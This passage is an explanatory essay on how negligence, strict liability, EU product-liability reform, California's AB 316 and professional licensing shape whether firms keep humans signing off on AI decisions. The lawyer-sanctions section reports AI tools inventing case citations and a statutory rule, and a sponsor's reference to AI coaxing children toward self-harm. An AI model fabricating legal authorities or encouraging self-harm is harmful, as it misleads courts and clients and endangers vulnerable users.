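# Legal liability and the demand for an accountable human as reasons to keep people signing off on AI decisions

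## The argument and the legal ideas behind it

Human sign-off means that a named person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a report that software has drafted, or a loan officer confirms a refusal that a scoring model recommends. This takes time and money, and writers on AI disagree about how long firms will keep paying for it.

The argument that human sign-off will disappear rests on competition. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment and supply. They predict that a company which insists on strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that hand over control, and may eventually be unable to compete at all. This is a forecast based on incentives, but some markets already work this way. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski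 and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point to stock trading, where algorithms complete the vast majority of trades and exploit price gaps in millionths of a second. A firm that made a person approve each trade would perform far worse.

The reply starts from the fact that when a decision goes wrong, somebody has to pay damages, face a licensing board or explain matters to an angry customer, and software can do none of this. A person who will answer for the decision is therefore an asset, and her salary may be cheap compared with the alternative. Firms face pressure to keep her from four sources, and Crootof and colleagues give an example of each. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. If a diagnostic program names the wrong disease and a physician goes along with it, the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer. Professional licensing reserves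 certain acts for licence-holders, so a program may recommend a drug but only an authorised professional can prescribe it. Insurers' terms can add a cost to leaving the human out. IDx-DR, one of the few medical systems that diagnose with no clinician involved, comes with malpractice insurance for that reason. Customers can also punish a firm that has nobody to answer to them, so a company with a reputation to protect may keep a person in the decision even where no law requires one.

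### One refused loan

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to advise on business loans. The firm that built the system is called the developer, and the bank is called the deployer because it uses the system in its own decisions. A baker applies for $80,000 to open a second shop. The system wrongly attributes a stranger's unpaid debts to her and recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer confirms the refusal with a click, and the baker loses her deposit and the lease she had lined up.

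Negligence, also called fault-based liability, arises only if the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The baker would have to show that the bank owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused her loss. An error alone is not enough. If the bank tested the system properly, and the officer checked the file and still could not have seen the mix-up, the baker gets nothing. (A real baker would face a further obstacle: courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and she would probably do better under a statute on credit reporting or discrimination. The example only serves to show how the rules divide the work.)

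The standard of care is the level of care a court expects, and courts often base it on what competent members of a trade or profession do. If other lenders have an officer open the credit file before every refusal, a bank that skips this step looks careless. If no lender does this, the baker's lawyer has a harder case but could still win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tug owners at fault for going to sea without working radio receivers, even though most of the trade did the same. Courts generally give more weight to custom when judging doctors and other professionals. Firms' own habits therefore help set the standard that courts later apply to them. A bank takes a risk if it drops its reviewers while most others keep theirs, but the risk shrinks as other banks follow.

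Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The baker can therefore sue the bank for the officer's careless click, and she will, because the bank has the money. The AI system is not an employee, so the doctrine does not cover its mistake directly. She would need to find someone who was careless in choosing the system, setting it up or checking its output.

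Under strict liability, care is no defence, so the bank would have to pay for the baker's loss however thoroughly it had tested and reviewed. Such rules often cover defective products but do not normally apply to lending. The officer's review would still be worth paying for if it prevented errors, but it would no longer help the bank as proof that it had been careful. How this would affect the cost of keeping reviewers is an unsettled question in Europe's reform of product liability.

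### When a reviewer is worth the money

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), and as it happens the precaution in dispute was a human being. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo. The attendant who should have been aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due if its cost B is lower than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

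B < P × L

He concluded that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight.

Suppose an officer at the bank costs $45 an hour and needs twenty minutes to check a refusal against the applicant's file, so B is $15. If the AI wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant $6,000 on average, P × L is $30, and a bank that skips the check is negligent by Hand's test. But this assumes that the officer catches every error. If she catches a third of them, the check prevents only $10 of harm per file, and the bank can skip it without being negligent. If the system improves until it wrongly refuses only one applicant in 1,000, P × L falls to $6, and the check costs more than it saves even if the officer catches every error. Courts seldom have figures this precise, and judges use the formula more to guide their reasoning than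 to calculate an answer.

Much therefore depends on how the officer uses her twenty minutes. Substantive review is review by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to find an error and change the outcome. A rubber stamp is sign-off that almost never changes the outcome, because the reviewer does not or cannot examine the decision. A thirty-second sign-off costs the bank less than 40 cents and prevents almost no harm, but it may still save the bank money. If the record of a named officer's approval makes claims harder to win, and so reduces expected legal costs by a dollar a file, the bank gains without protecting any applicants. That dollar is the signature's shield value, meaning the reduction in expected legal cost that a firm gets from having a human sign off, apart from any reduction in harm.

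Having an employee sign off on decisions gives a firm only limited protection, because under vicarious liability a bank is also liable for its officer's mistakes. The protection is stronger when the human works for a different firm. If a developer's program only advises a physician, the physician may face the malpractice claim instead of the developer. Crootof and colleagues argue that this possibility encourages developers to avoid building systems that diagnose on their own.

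### How law brings people in, and pushes them out

Many rules besides negligence affect whether the bank keeps its officer, and legislators wrote a good number of them before anyone had AI in mind. Crootof and colleagues surveyed such rules in fields from medicine to warfare. They define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and they sort the rules into those that require, encourage or discourage that person's involvement. They knew of no law that forbids it.

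Some laws explicitly require human oversight of automated decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, had compiled more than forty policies that call for such oversight in government decisions. Colorado's law on facial recognition is unusually specific. When a government agency uses the technology for decisions with legal effects on individuals, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. Other laws may have the same effect unintentionally. Two international conventions on road traffic, from 1949 and 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, and a court could apply that requirement to autonomous cars.

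Where the law encourages a human presence without requiring it, it does so by letting a firm avoid something, such as a regulator. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US statute of 2016, software that makes recommendations to a health professional is likely not a medical device if the professional can review the basis for them. It then avoids the Food and Drug Administration's slow and costly approval process. The team at Duke University that built Sepsis Watch, an alert system for sepsis, worked closely with officials to make sure that it qualified for this exemption. The exemption depends on what the designer intends, even though the process may run perfectly well without the professional.

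Organizations may also keep a human involved to avoid lawsuits. As long as courts place liability on the person involved at the moment of harm, a system's designers have a reason to make sure there is one, and Crootof and colleagues observe that "this incentive structure carries no requirement that the human be effective." A human can also shield a decision from challenge on procedural grounds. Teachers in Houston went to court over an algorithm that scored their performance, and in 2017 a federal judge accepted that they could not contest the scores without access to its equations and code. The teachers would have had a harder case if an official had weighed the scores before deciding, so American government bodies have a strong incentive to give some human a role.

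Law can also discourage human review. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept people from looking at much of the material it collected, on the theory that processing by machine alone would not count as a "search" under the Constitution. Malpractice law could have a similar effect if following a very accurate AI became the standard of care, because a doctor who overruled it would take on the risk. Where no law applies, firms decide based on speed and cost. The reply to the competition argument therefore has to rest on specific legal rules that make a person's presence worth more to the firm than the delay she causes.

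### Blame without control

If a firm benefits from having someone on the spot to blame, the person it puts there may be held responsible for events she could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it.

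One of her two main cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they decided that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Plant managers had known about the pipe problem for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission stressed it too, although its report also traced the accident to "systemic" problems.

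Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without a reading the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and kept it up through a stall, when he needed to push it down. The design of the aircraft made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose pointed so steeply that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the tubes on other aircraft.

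Elish argues that operators received more of the blame than their share of control warranted, since designers, managers and regulators also controlled these systems. She does not claim that the operators were blameless, and writes that at Three Mile Island their actions led to the accident and made it worse. In aviation, the mismatch between blame and control comes partly from the law, because a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

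Elish notes that moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer because the technician had no way to know of the fault and investigators had spent months on the causes before the case became public. Elish also writes about how people, mainly Americans, perceive blame, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. Crootof and colleagues apply the idea to law. They suggest that the term "legal crumple zone" would fit equally well, and report that American judges regularly place liability for robot accidents on the human in the loop rather than on the more distant people who designed, bought or deployed the machine.

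### What to ask of a signature

The operators at Three Mile Island had working pump switches and used them, but they lacked information. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to recover, but the two junior ones had spent most of their flying hours watching automation and had little practice without it. A reviewer can likewise fail because she lacks just one of the things she needs. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), she needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the standing to intervene and a practical way to change the decision; without these her approval is mostly a formality. Roughly the same conditions make blame deserved. Crootof and colleagues write that someone with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately bear responsibility for it.

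Substantive review and a rubber stamp are hard to tell apart from outside, since each leaves a name and a date in the file. A low number of overrides is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because a very accurate AI gives even a diligent reviewer little to correct. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while actual control weakens. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, liken the careless use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing. Starting with good intentions does not guarantee substantive review, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, affects conscientious people too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also describe an "approval fatigue" in which users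 facing repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Four questions apply wherever a person signs off on a machine's decision, whether in a hospital, a boardroom or the driver's seat of an automated car. Who is liable if the decision is wrong? Does that liability keep a human involved? Can that human detect an error and stop it? Does anyone check that they do? Liability can easily keep a human involved without ensuring that they can catch errors or that anyone checks their work. The bank is liable for its loan officer's decisions, which may well be why she still has a job. But with thirty seconds per file, she will not notice a stranger's debts in the baker's record, and the bank will not find out that she can't catch such errors unless somebody reviews her refusals.

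## Fault-based and strict liability in Europe's product liability reform

Under fault-based liability, a person's signature on an AI decision is an inexpensive way for a firm to show that it took care. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so the signature is worth paying for only if it prevents harm. The European Union is about to make AI developers strictly liable for some kinds of damage. But the firms that use AI decide whether to pay for a reviewer, and most of them will stay under fault-based law.

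### What the directive changes

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer pays for damage that its defective product causes, whether or not it was careless. The main change for AI is that software now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, or is supplied as a subscription service. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. Open-source software shared outside commercial activity is exempt. Information as such is not a product, so it is somewhat unclear whether the directive covers a program whose only failing is bad advice.

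The developer is liable for an error only if the claimant proves that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court may well accept that people cannot expect software to be right every time. The developer is also not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may withdraw this defence for particular types of product.

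Suppose a hospital buys software to calculate drug doses, a pharmacist approves each dose, and a patient receives an overdose. The patient can't see how the program calculated the dose. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can make the developer disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how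 the AI works. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The pharmacist's approval does little to protect the developer from the patient's claim. When a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, though national law may let it recover part of that from the hospital. The 1985 directive has a similar rule, but the new one applies to software beyond dispute. This rule weakens the incentive Crootof and colleagues described for developers to build tools that only advise, so that a professional will face the claim.

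The developer could still argue that the program was not defective, because it was designed for use with a pharmacist checking every dose. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, address part of this argument. They state that warnings do not make a defective product safe, and that a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a user losing concentration while operating a machine. The patient's lawyer could argue that the same applies to a pharmacist who has stopped reading the doses after approving 900 correct ones in a row.

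### The claims that stay with fault-based law

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work; and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. The baker who lost her lease over a mistaken loan refusal would get nothing, nor would a job applicant whom a hiring program rejected because of her sex. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) criticised the EU's liability rules for concentrating on material harm and neglecting bias and the financial losses that faulty AI causes.

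The directive also limits who can be held strictly liable. It covers manufacturers of products and components, importers, the manufacturer's authorised representative and, in some circumstances, warehousing firms, distributors and online platforms. A hospital or bank that merely uses a system it has bought is not covered. It counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's and puts the result into service. Otherwise, anyone suing it has to rely on national law, usually contract or negligence, which the directive does not change. Strict liability therefore falls mainly on developers, although most reviewers work for deployers.

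The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that implement it. As of early October 2026, it is uncertain how many of the 27 will be on time. Claimants in a country that is late will be in a weak position, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that an individual cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. National judges could only interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

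The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so no court can have applied them yet. An AI system already on sale stays under the 1985 rules until an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially, at which point it counts as a new product.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

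The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a companion proposal to the Product Liability Directive, would have helped victims whom that directive leaves out. It covered fault-based claims against both developers and users, for any loss that national law compensates. It would have made these claims easier to prove, without creating new liability or changing any country's definition of fault. A court could have ordered the developer or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and if a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant showed that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output had harmed her, the court would also have presumed that the fault had influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely.

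Critics focused on the proposal's exception for human decisions. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on Wachter, write that excluding systems in which a human played a role gave firms an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. The think tank cep also read the proposal as not applying where an AI system had only provided information for a decision.

The exception is in recital 15, which excludes damage caused by "a human assessment followed by a human act or omission" where the AI only gave information or advice that the person took into account. The European Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so proving causation is no harder than it would be without AI. The articles do not repeat this wording, but they do limit the directive to damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Recitals help judges interpret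 a directive but do not bind them as articles do.

The criticism is therefore right about the incentive, but a firm's gain would have been limited. A bank with a nominal loan officer would have remained liable under ordinary negligence law, and the baker would have lost only the directive's help with disclosure and causation. She could also have argued that a click on an unread file is not an "assessment". But the bank holds the records that would show how long the officer spent on the file, and to obtain them under the directive she would first have had to persuade a court that her claim plausibly fell within its scope.

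For claims within its scope, the proposal pushed firms towards better oversight. Faults that could trigger the presumption of causation included a developer's failure to design a high-risk system for the effective human oversight that the AI Act requires, and a user's failure to monitor the system according to its instructions. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, called the regime contradictory in its treatment of systems that combine people and AI. She wanted the directive to cover all such systems, whatever role the person was supposed to play. People often defer to machines, so when harm is traced to a human act, the person who acted may have had little influence on the result. Botero Arcila also cites an expert group advising the Commission, which found that national laws usually treat whoever operates a system, such as the driver of an automated car, as though they fully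 controlled it.

The Commission also postponed the question of strict liability for firms that use AI. The European Parliament had asked for a limited form of it in 2020, but most businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation considered it disproportionate. The proposal promised a review five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, which would have considered both strict liability and compulsory insurance. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach to liability half-hearted. In the end even the help with proof was lost. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and as of September 2026 no successor was planned, according to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. (Bauer runs a compliance consultancy.)

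### One decision under three rules

Suppose a firm uses AI for a decision that has a one in 500 chance of going wrong and causing a loss of 100,000 euros. The firm can let the AI decide alone. It can also pay 60 euros for substantive review, which halves the chance of harm, or pay 2 euros to have an employee click to approve the decision, which does not change the chance of harm. Expected harm per decision is 200 euros without substantive review and 100 euros with it. Since the review costs 60 euros and prevents 100 euros of expected harm, a firm that skips it is negligent by Learned Hand's test.

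Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whatever it did. Under fault-based liability, whether it pays depends largely on what the court looks at. One court might accept any sign-off as due care and treat a missing sign-off as carelessness. Another might look at the quality of the review and ask whether a reasonable firm would have done one and whether this firm really did. The table gives the firm's expected cost per decision in euros, including the cost of the review or the click. The lower half gives the same costs for a more accurate AI, whose chance of harm is 0.0005.

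| Chance of harm | Legal rule | No review | Substantive review | Token click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Strict liability | 200 | 160 | 202 |
| 0.002 | Fault, court looks for a signature | 200 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.002 | Fault, court inspects quality | 200 | 60 | 202 |
| 0.0005 | Strict liability | 50 | 85 | 52 |
| 0.0005 | Fault, court looks for a signature | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.0005 | Fault, court inspects quality | 0 | 60 | 2 |

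With the less accurate AI, the firm pays for substantive review under strict liability, and also when a court checks the quality of the review. If the court checks only for a signature, the firm pays someone just to click "approve". This saves the firm 58 euros per decision compared with substantive review, but its victims suffer twice as much harm.

With the more accurate AI, substantive review still costs 60 euros but prevents only 25 euros of harm. Under strict liability, skipping review is now cheaper for the firm, and a court that inspects the quality of review would not find the firm negligent for doing so. Review breaks even when the chance of harm is 0.0012. Below that, a human reviewer costs more than she saves, so a liability rule that makes firms weigh the full harm will lead them to drop her. Firms will keep a human only if the court looks for a signature, and she will then approve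 decisions without substantive review.

No legal system openly accepts just any click of approval by a reviewer as due care, and an employer is vicariously liable for a careless one. But the claimant has to prove that the reviewer was careless, and a name and date in a file aren't enough to show that. Bauer observes that outsiders can see whether a firm assigned and trained a reviewer, which is a poor guide to whether the reviewer could have overturned the machine's output. If claimants can't find out how a firm reviews its decisions, a conscientious court may reach much the same results as one that only checks for signatures.

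The same figures give a more exact account of shield value. Let p₀ be the chance of harm without sign-off and p₁ the chance with it. Let q₀ be a victim's chance of recovering damages if nobody signed, and q₁ her chance if somebody did. L is the loss. Sign-off then reduces the firm's expected legal cost by:

q₀p₀L − q₁p₁L = q₀(p₀ − p₁)L + (q₀ − q₁)p₁L

The term q₀(p₀ − p₁)L is what the firm saves because less harm occurs. The term (q₀ − q₁)p₁L is the shield value, which is what the firm saves because victims of the remaining harm are less likely to win. If the chance of harm is 0.002 and the court only looks for a signature, a click prevents no harm and has a shield value of 200 euros. Substantive review saves the firm 100 euros by preventing harm and has a shield value of another 100 euros. Under strict liability a signature does not affect the victim's chance of winning, so q₀ equals q₁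 and the shield value is zero.

A token click can save the firm money even if courts are hard to fool. When the expected harm is 200 euros, a click that costs 2 euros is worthwhile if it lowers a victim's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. The firm would choose substantive review only if courts saw through more than 29 per cent of token clicks, since the expected cost of a click would then exceed 60 euros.

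Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the standard economic account, showed that either rule leads firms to take the right precautions if courts can observe how much care a firm took and set the required level correctly. But firms undertake more of the risky activity under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard does not pay for the harm that remains. In the example, a firm that reviews properly pays 60 euros per decision and its victims bear the other 100. A decision that earns the firm 120 euros is then profitable, although the review and the harm together cost 160. Under strict liability, the firm would pay the full 160 and would not make the decision.

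### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that the firm can pay. If its assets fall short of the harm, it can lose only what it owns, a point Bauer takes from Shavell's later work of 1986. Under strict liability at a chance of harm of 0.002, a firm with less than 60,000 euros will skip substantive review, because halving its expected loss would save less than the 60 euros that review costs. Under fault-based liability, if the court inspects the quality of review, proper review removes the firm's whole exposure and so remains worthwhile down to assets of 30,000 euros. If the court only looks for a signature, a firm with little more than 1,000 euros would still pay for the sign-off click.

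The table also assumes that every victim finds out what happened, sues and proves her case. If only half of them do, the strict-liability figures become 100 euros with no review, 110 with substantive review and 102 with a click, so the firm stops reviewing. The disclosure duties and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive raise the share of victims who succeed. Without them, strict liability may give a firm less reason to review than it does in the table.

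Damages also have to match the loss. If courts award only half of it, perhaps because they do not compensate some kinds of harm, the effect on the firm is the same as if half the victims never sued. Excessive awards have the opposite effect. With the more accurate AI and awards of 300,000 euros, strict liability would cost the firm 150 euros per decision without review and 135 with it, so the firm would pay for review even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

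In the table, victims of a careless firm always recover damages. In an actual negligence case, a victim would have to show that a proper review would have caught the error, and only half of the victims in the example could do so. If the court inspects the quality of review, this lowers the firm's expected cost of having no reviewer from 200 to 100 euros at the higher error rate. That is still more than the 60 euros a proper review costs, so the firm's choice stays the same.

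The firm that pays damages often does not employ the reviewer. A developer liable under the Product Liability Directive does not employ the hospital's pharmacist and can influence her work only through design, instructions and contracts. In *Liability for Robots II* (2022), Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed that operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence and that the manufacturer pay for the rest. This rule would give operators a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to invest in safer machines.

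For the decision in the table, their rule would make the deployer spend 60 euros on substantive review and the developer pay for the remaining 100 euros of harm. The developer would gain from every improvement in its product. But this works only if the court can tell substantive review from a click of approval. If it cannot, the deployer spends 2 euros and the developer pays for 200 euros of harm, half of which the deployer could have prevented.

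### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars firms, including those with no human reviewer, from arguing that the machine acted on its own. It passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* records, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor linked it to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, and the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents it as a simple but powerful guardrail.

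*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under a recital to the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour similarly remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature restated the state's general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff still has to prove that lack of care, and a defendant may still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the bill's prohibition narrow but targeted. A bank that lets software refuse loans can't blame the software, but it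 can still argue that it chose and tested the software carefully.

Defendants may also present evidence that other people were at fault, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. This preserves much of a human reviewer's value to a developer, because each defendant in a Californian negligence case over a personal injury pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own share of the fault. If a jury puts 70 per cent of the blame for an overdose on the hospital and its pharmacist, the developer of the dosing software pays 30 per cent of those damages. Under the EU directive, the developer of a defective program would owe the patient full compensation and could try to recover the hospital's share only afterwards.

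## Lawyers: invented citations and the duty to sign

Under negligence law, a firm may drop its human reviewer and risk being sued. Professional licensing removes that option by reserving certain work for people who have passed the profession's tests. A regulator can end a licence-holder's career if she breaks the profession's rules. In England, section 14 of the Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence for an unauthorised person to run a lawsuit on someone else's behalf. The law firm Beale & Co explains that the test for who is running it is who has responsibility, direction and control. American states have similar bans. People may represent themselves, but if an AI system drafts a brief for a paying client, a licensed human still has to file it.

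Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in an American federal court certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", regardless of who or what wrote the text. If she later learns that a claim is baseless and keeps arguing it, she also breaks the rule. The judge can reprimand her, fine her, order her to take a course or refer her to the disciplinary authorities, and her firm normally shares the responsibility. Unlike the bank's loan officer, who could leave the damages to her employer, a lawyer can lose her own money and licence.

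### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, sued in a state court, but the airline moved the case to a federal court. Schwartz was not admitted to practise there, so another lawyer had to sign the filings. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, did so while Schwartz continued to do all the legal work. The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes what followed in detail.

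In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue the point and then repeatedly asked for supporting cases, which it made up. On 1 March LoDuca signed the resulting paper under penalty of perjury. He had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but had not looked up any of the cases.

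Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz unread. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was going away. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and attached what looked like excerpts from eight of the nine decisions. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had failed to find the full text of "Varghese" and had kept quiet about it. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after the judge had threatened sanctions.

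The judge had raised the matter himself, without a motion from Avianca, so he could impose sanctions only if he found bad faith. He found it in Schwartz's silence about the missing case and in LoDuca's signing without any inquiry. If LoDuca had made an inadequate inquiry, that might have been merely unreasonable rather than bad faith. The two men and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge took into account their remorse, their clean records and the heavy publicity. He also wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

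LoDuca was little more than a rubber stamp. But he was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have found the problem in minutes and had full authority to stop the filing. The licensing rule had brought him in as a second lawyer, and he knew less about the case than the first.

### From a trainee to a partner

England's leading case began with a homeless man's claim against a London council. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted the grounds. She cited five cases that did not exist and said a statute required something it only permitted. The council's solicitor wrote twice that he could not find the cases. Forey drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor at the law centre that had hired her told his paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it. In April 2025 a judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each for wasted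 costs, and had the matter referred to both their regulators.

The High Court then considered whether Forey was in contempt, which is punishable by up to two years in prison. She denied using AI. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the court reasoned that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement, and that either would be contempt. It still chose not to start proceedings. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) lists her junior status, doubts about her supervision and the existing referral to her regulator among the court's reasons. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed. The law centre did not check barristers' citations because it relied on their expertise.

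The court heard a second case alongside hers, in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research. Legal Cheek reports that the research apparently included 18 fictitious authorities. Hausfeld's *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA* quotes the court's description of "a lamentable failure" to check, for which the court referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, as they would check a trainee's work, and that public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response. They also warned managing partners and heads of chambers that courts would ask at future hearings what they had done to prevent such errors.

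A year later Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, made the same kind of mistake. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the High Court traces the letter containing the error through each person who should have caught it. The firm had made a routine application to transfer one insolvency practitioner's cases to others, and the judge asked what power he had to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. A junior lawyer put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting, which produced the text of a rule granting that power. The real rule with that number deals with who may apply. The program's output included repeated advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, apparently to no effect.

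The junior lawyer passed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power herself and found none, but she assumed her colleague had found one. A partner with more than 25 years' experience called the draft letter "good to go" about an hour after receiving it. The associate then gave it a cursory look, because the partner had already checked it. When the letter arrived, the judge looked up the rule. A second letter, also prepared with AI, claimed the invented wording had only been a summary.

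Automation bias explains the junior lawyer's mistake but not those of the two senior lawyers, who did not know that AI was involved. They trusted a colleague, and a second approval made the first seem safer. According to the Law Gazette, the judge meant his ruling as a "public admonishment" of the firm and its senior lawyers, and he found that the junior had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process". He named the partner and the associate but not the junior. The firm referred itself to the SRA and is paying its former clients' costs from the judge's first question onwards.

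Other rulings in 2026 also treated lawyers as responsible for their use of AI. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (2026) reports that in *Munir*, an English immigration tribunal warned that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI will probably be referred to the SRA. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse".

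French courts may have issued similar rulings, but the evidence is thin. Domenica Lista, a governance officer at the Italian company Leonardo, writes on the blog of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) that six French rulings between December 2025 and February 2026 made professionals fully liable when they delegate judgment to algorithms. She gives no court, party or case number for any of them, so a reader can't tell whether the judges ruled that broadly or whether the professionals were even lawyers. The claim deserves little weight until somebody identifies the judgments. She does identify an Italian ruling, Tribunal of Siracusa 338/2026, which she says treated uncritical reliance on AI-generated citations as professional negligence.

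### What 2,184 cases can show

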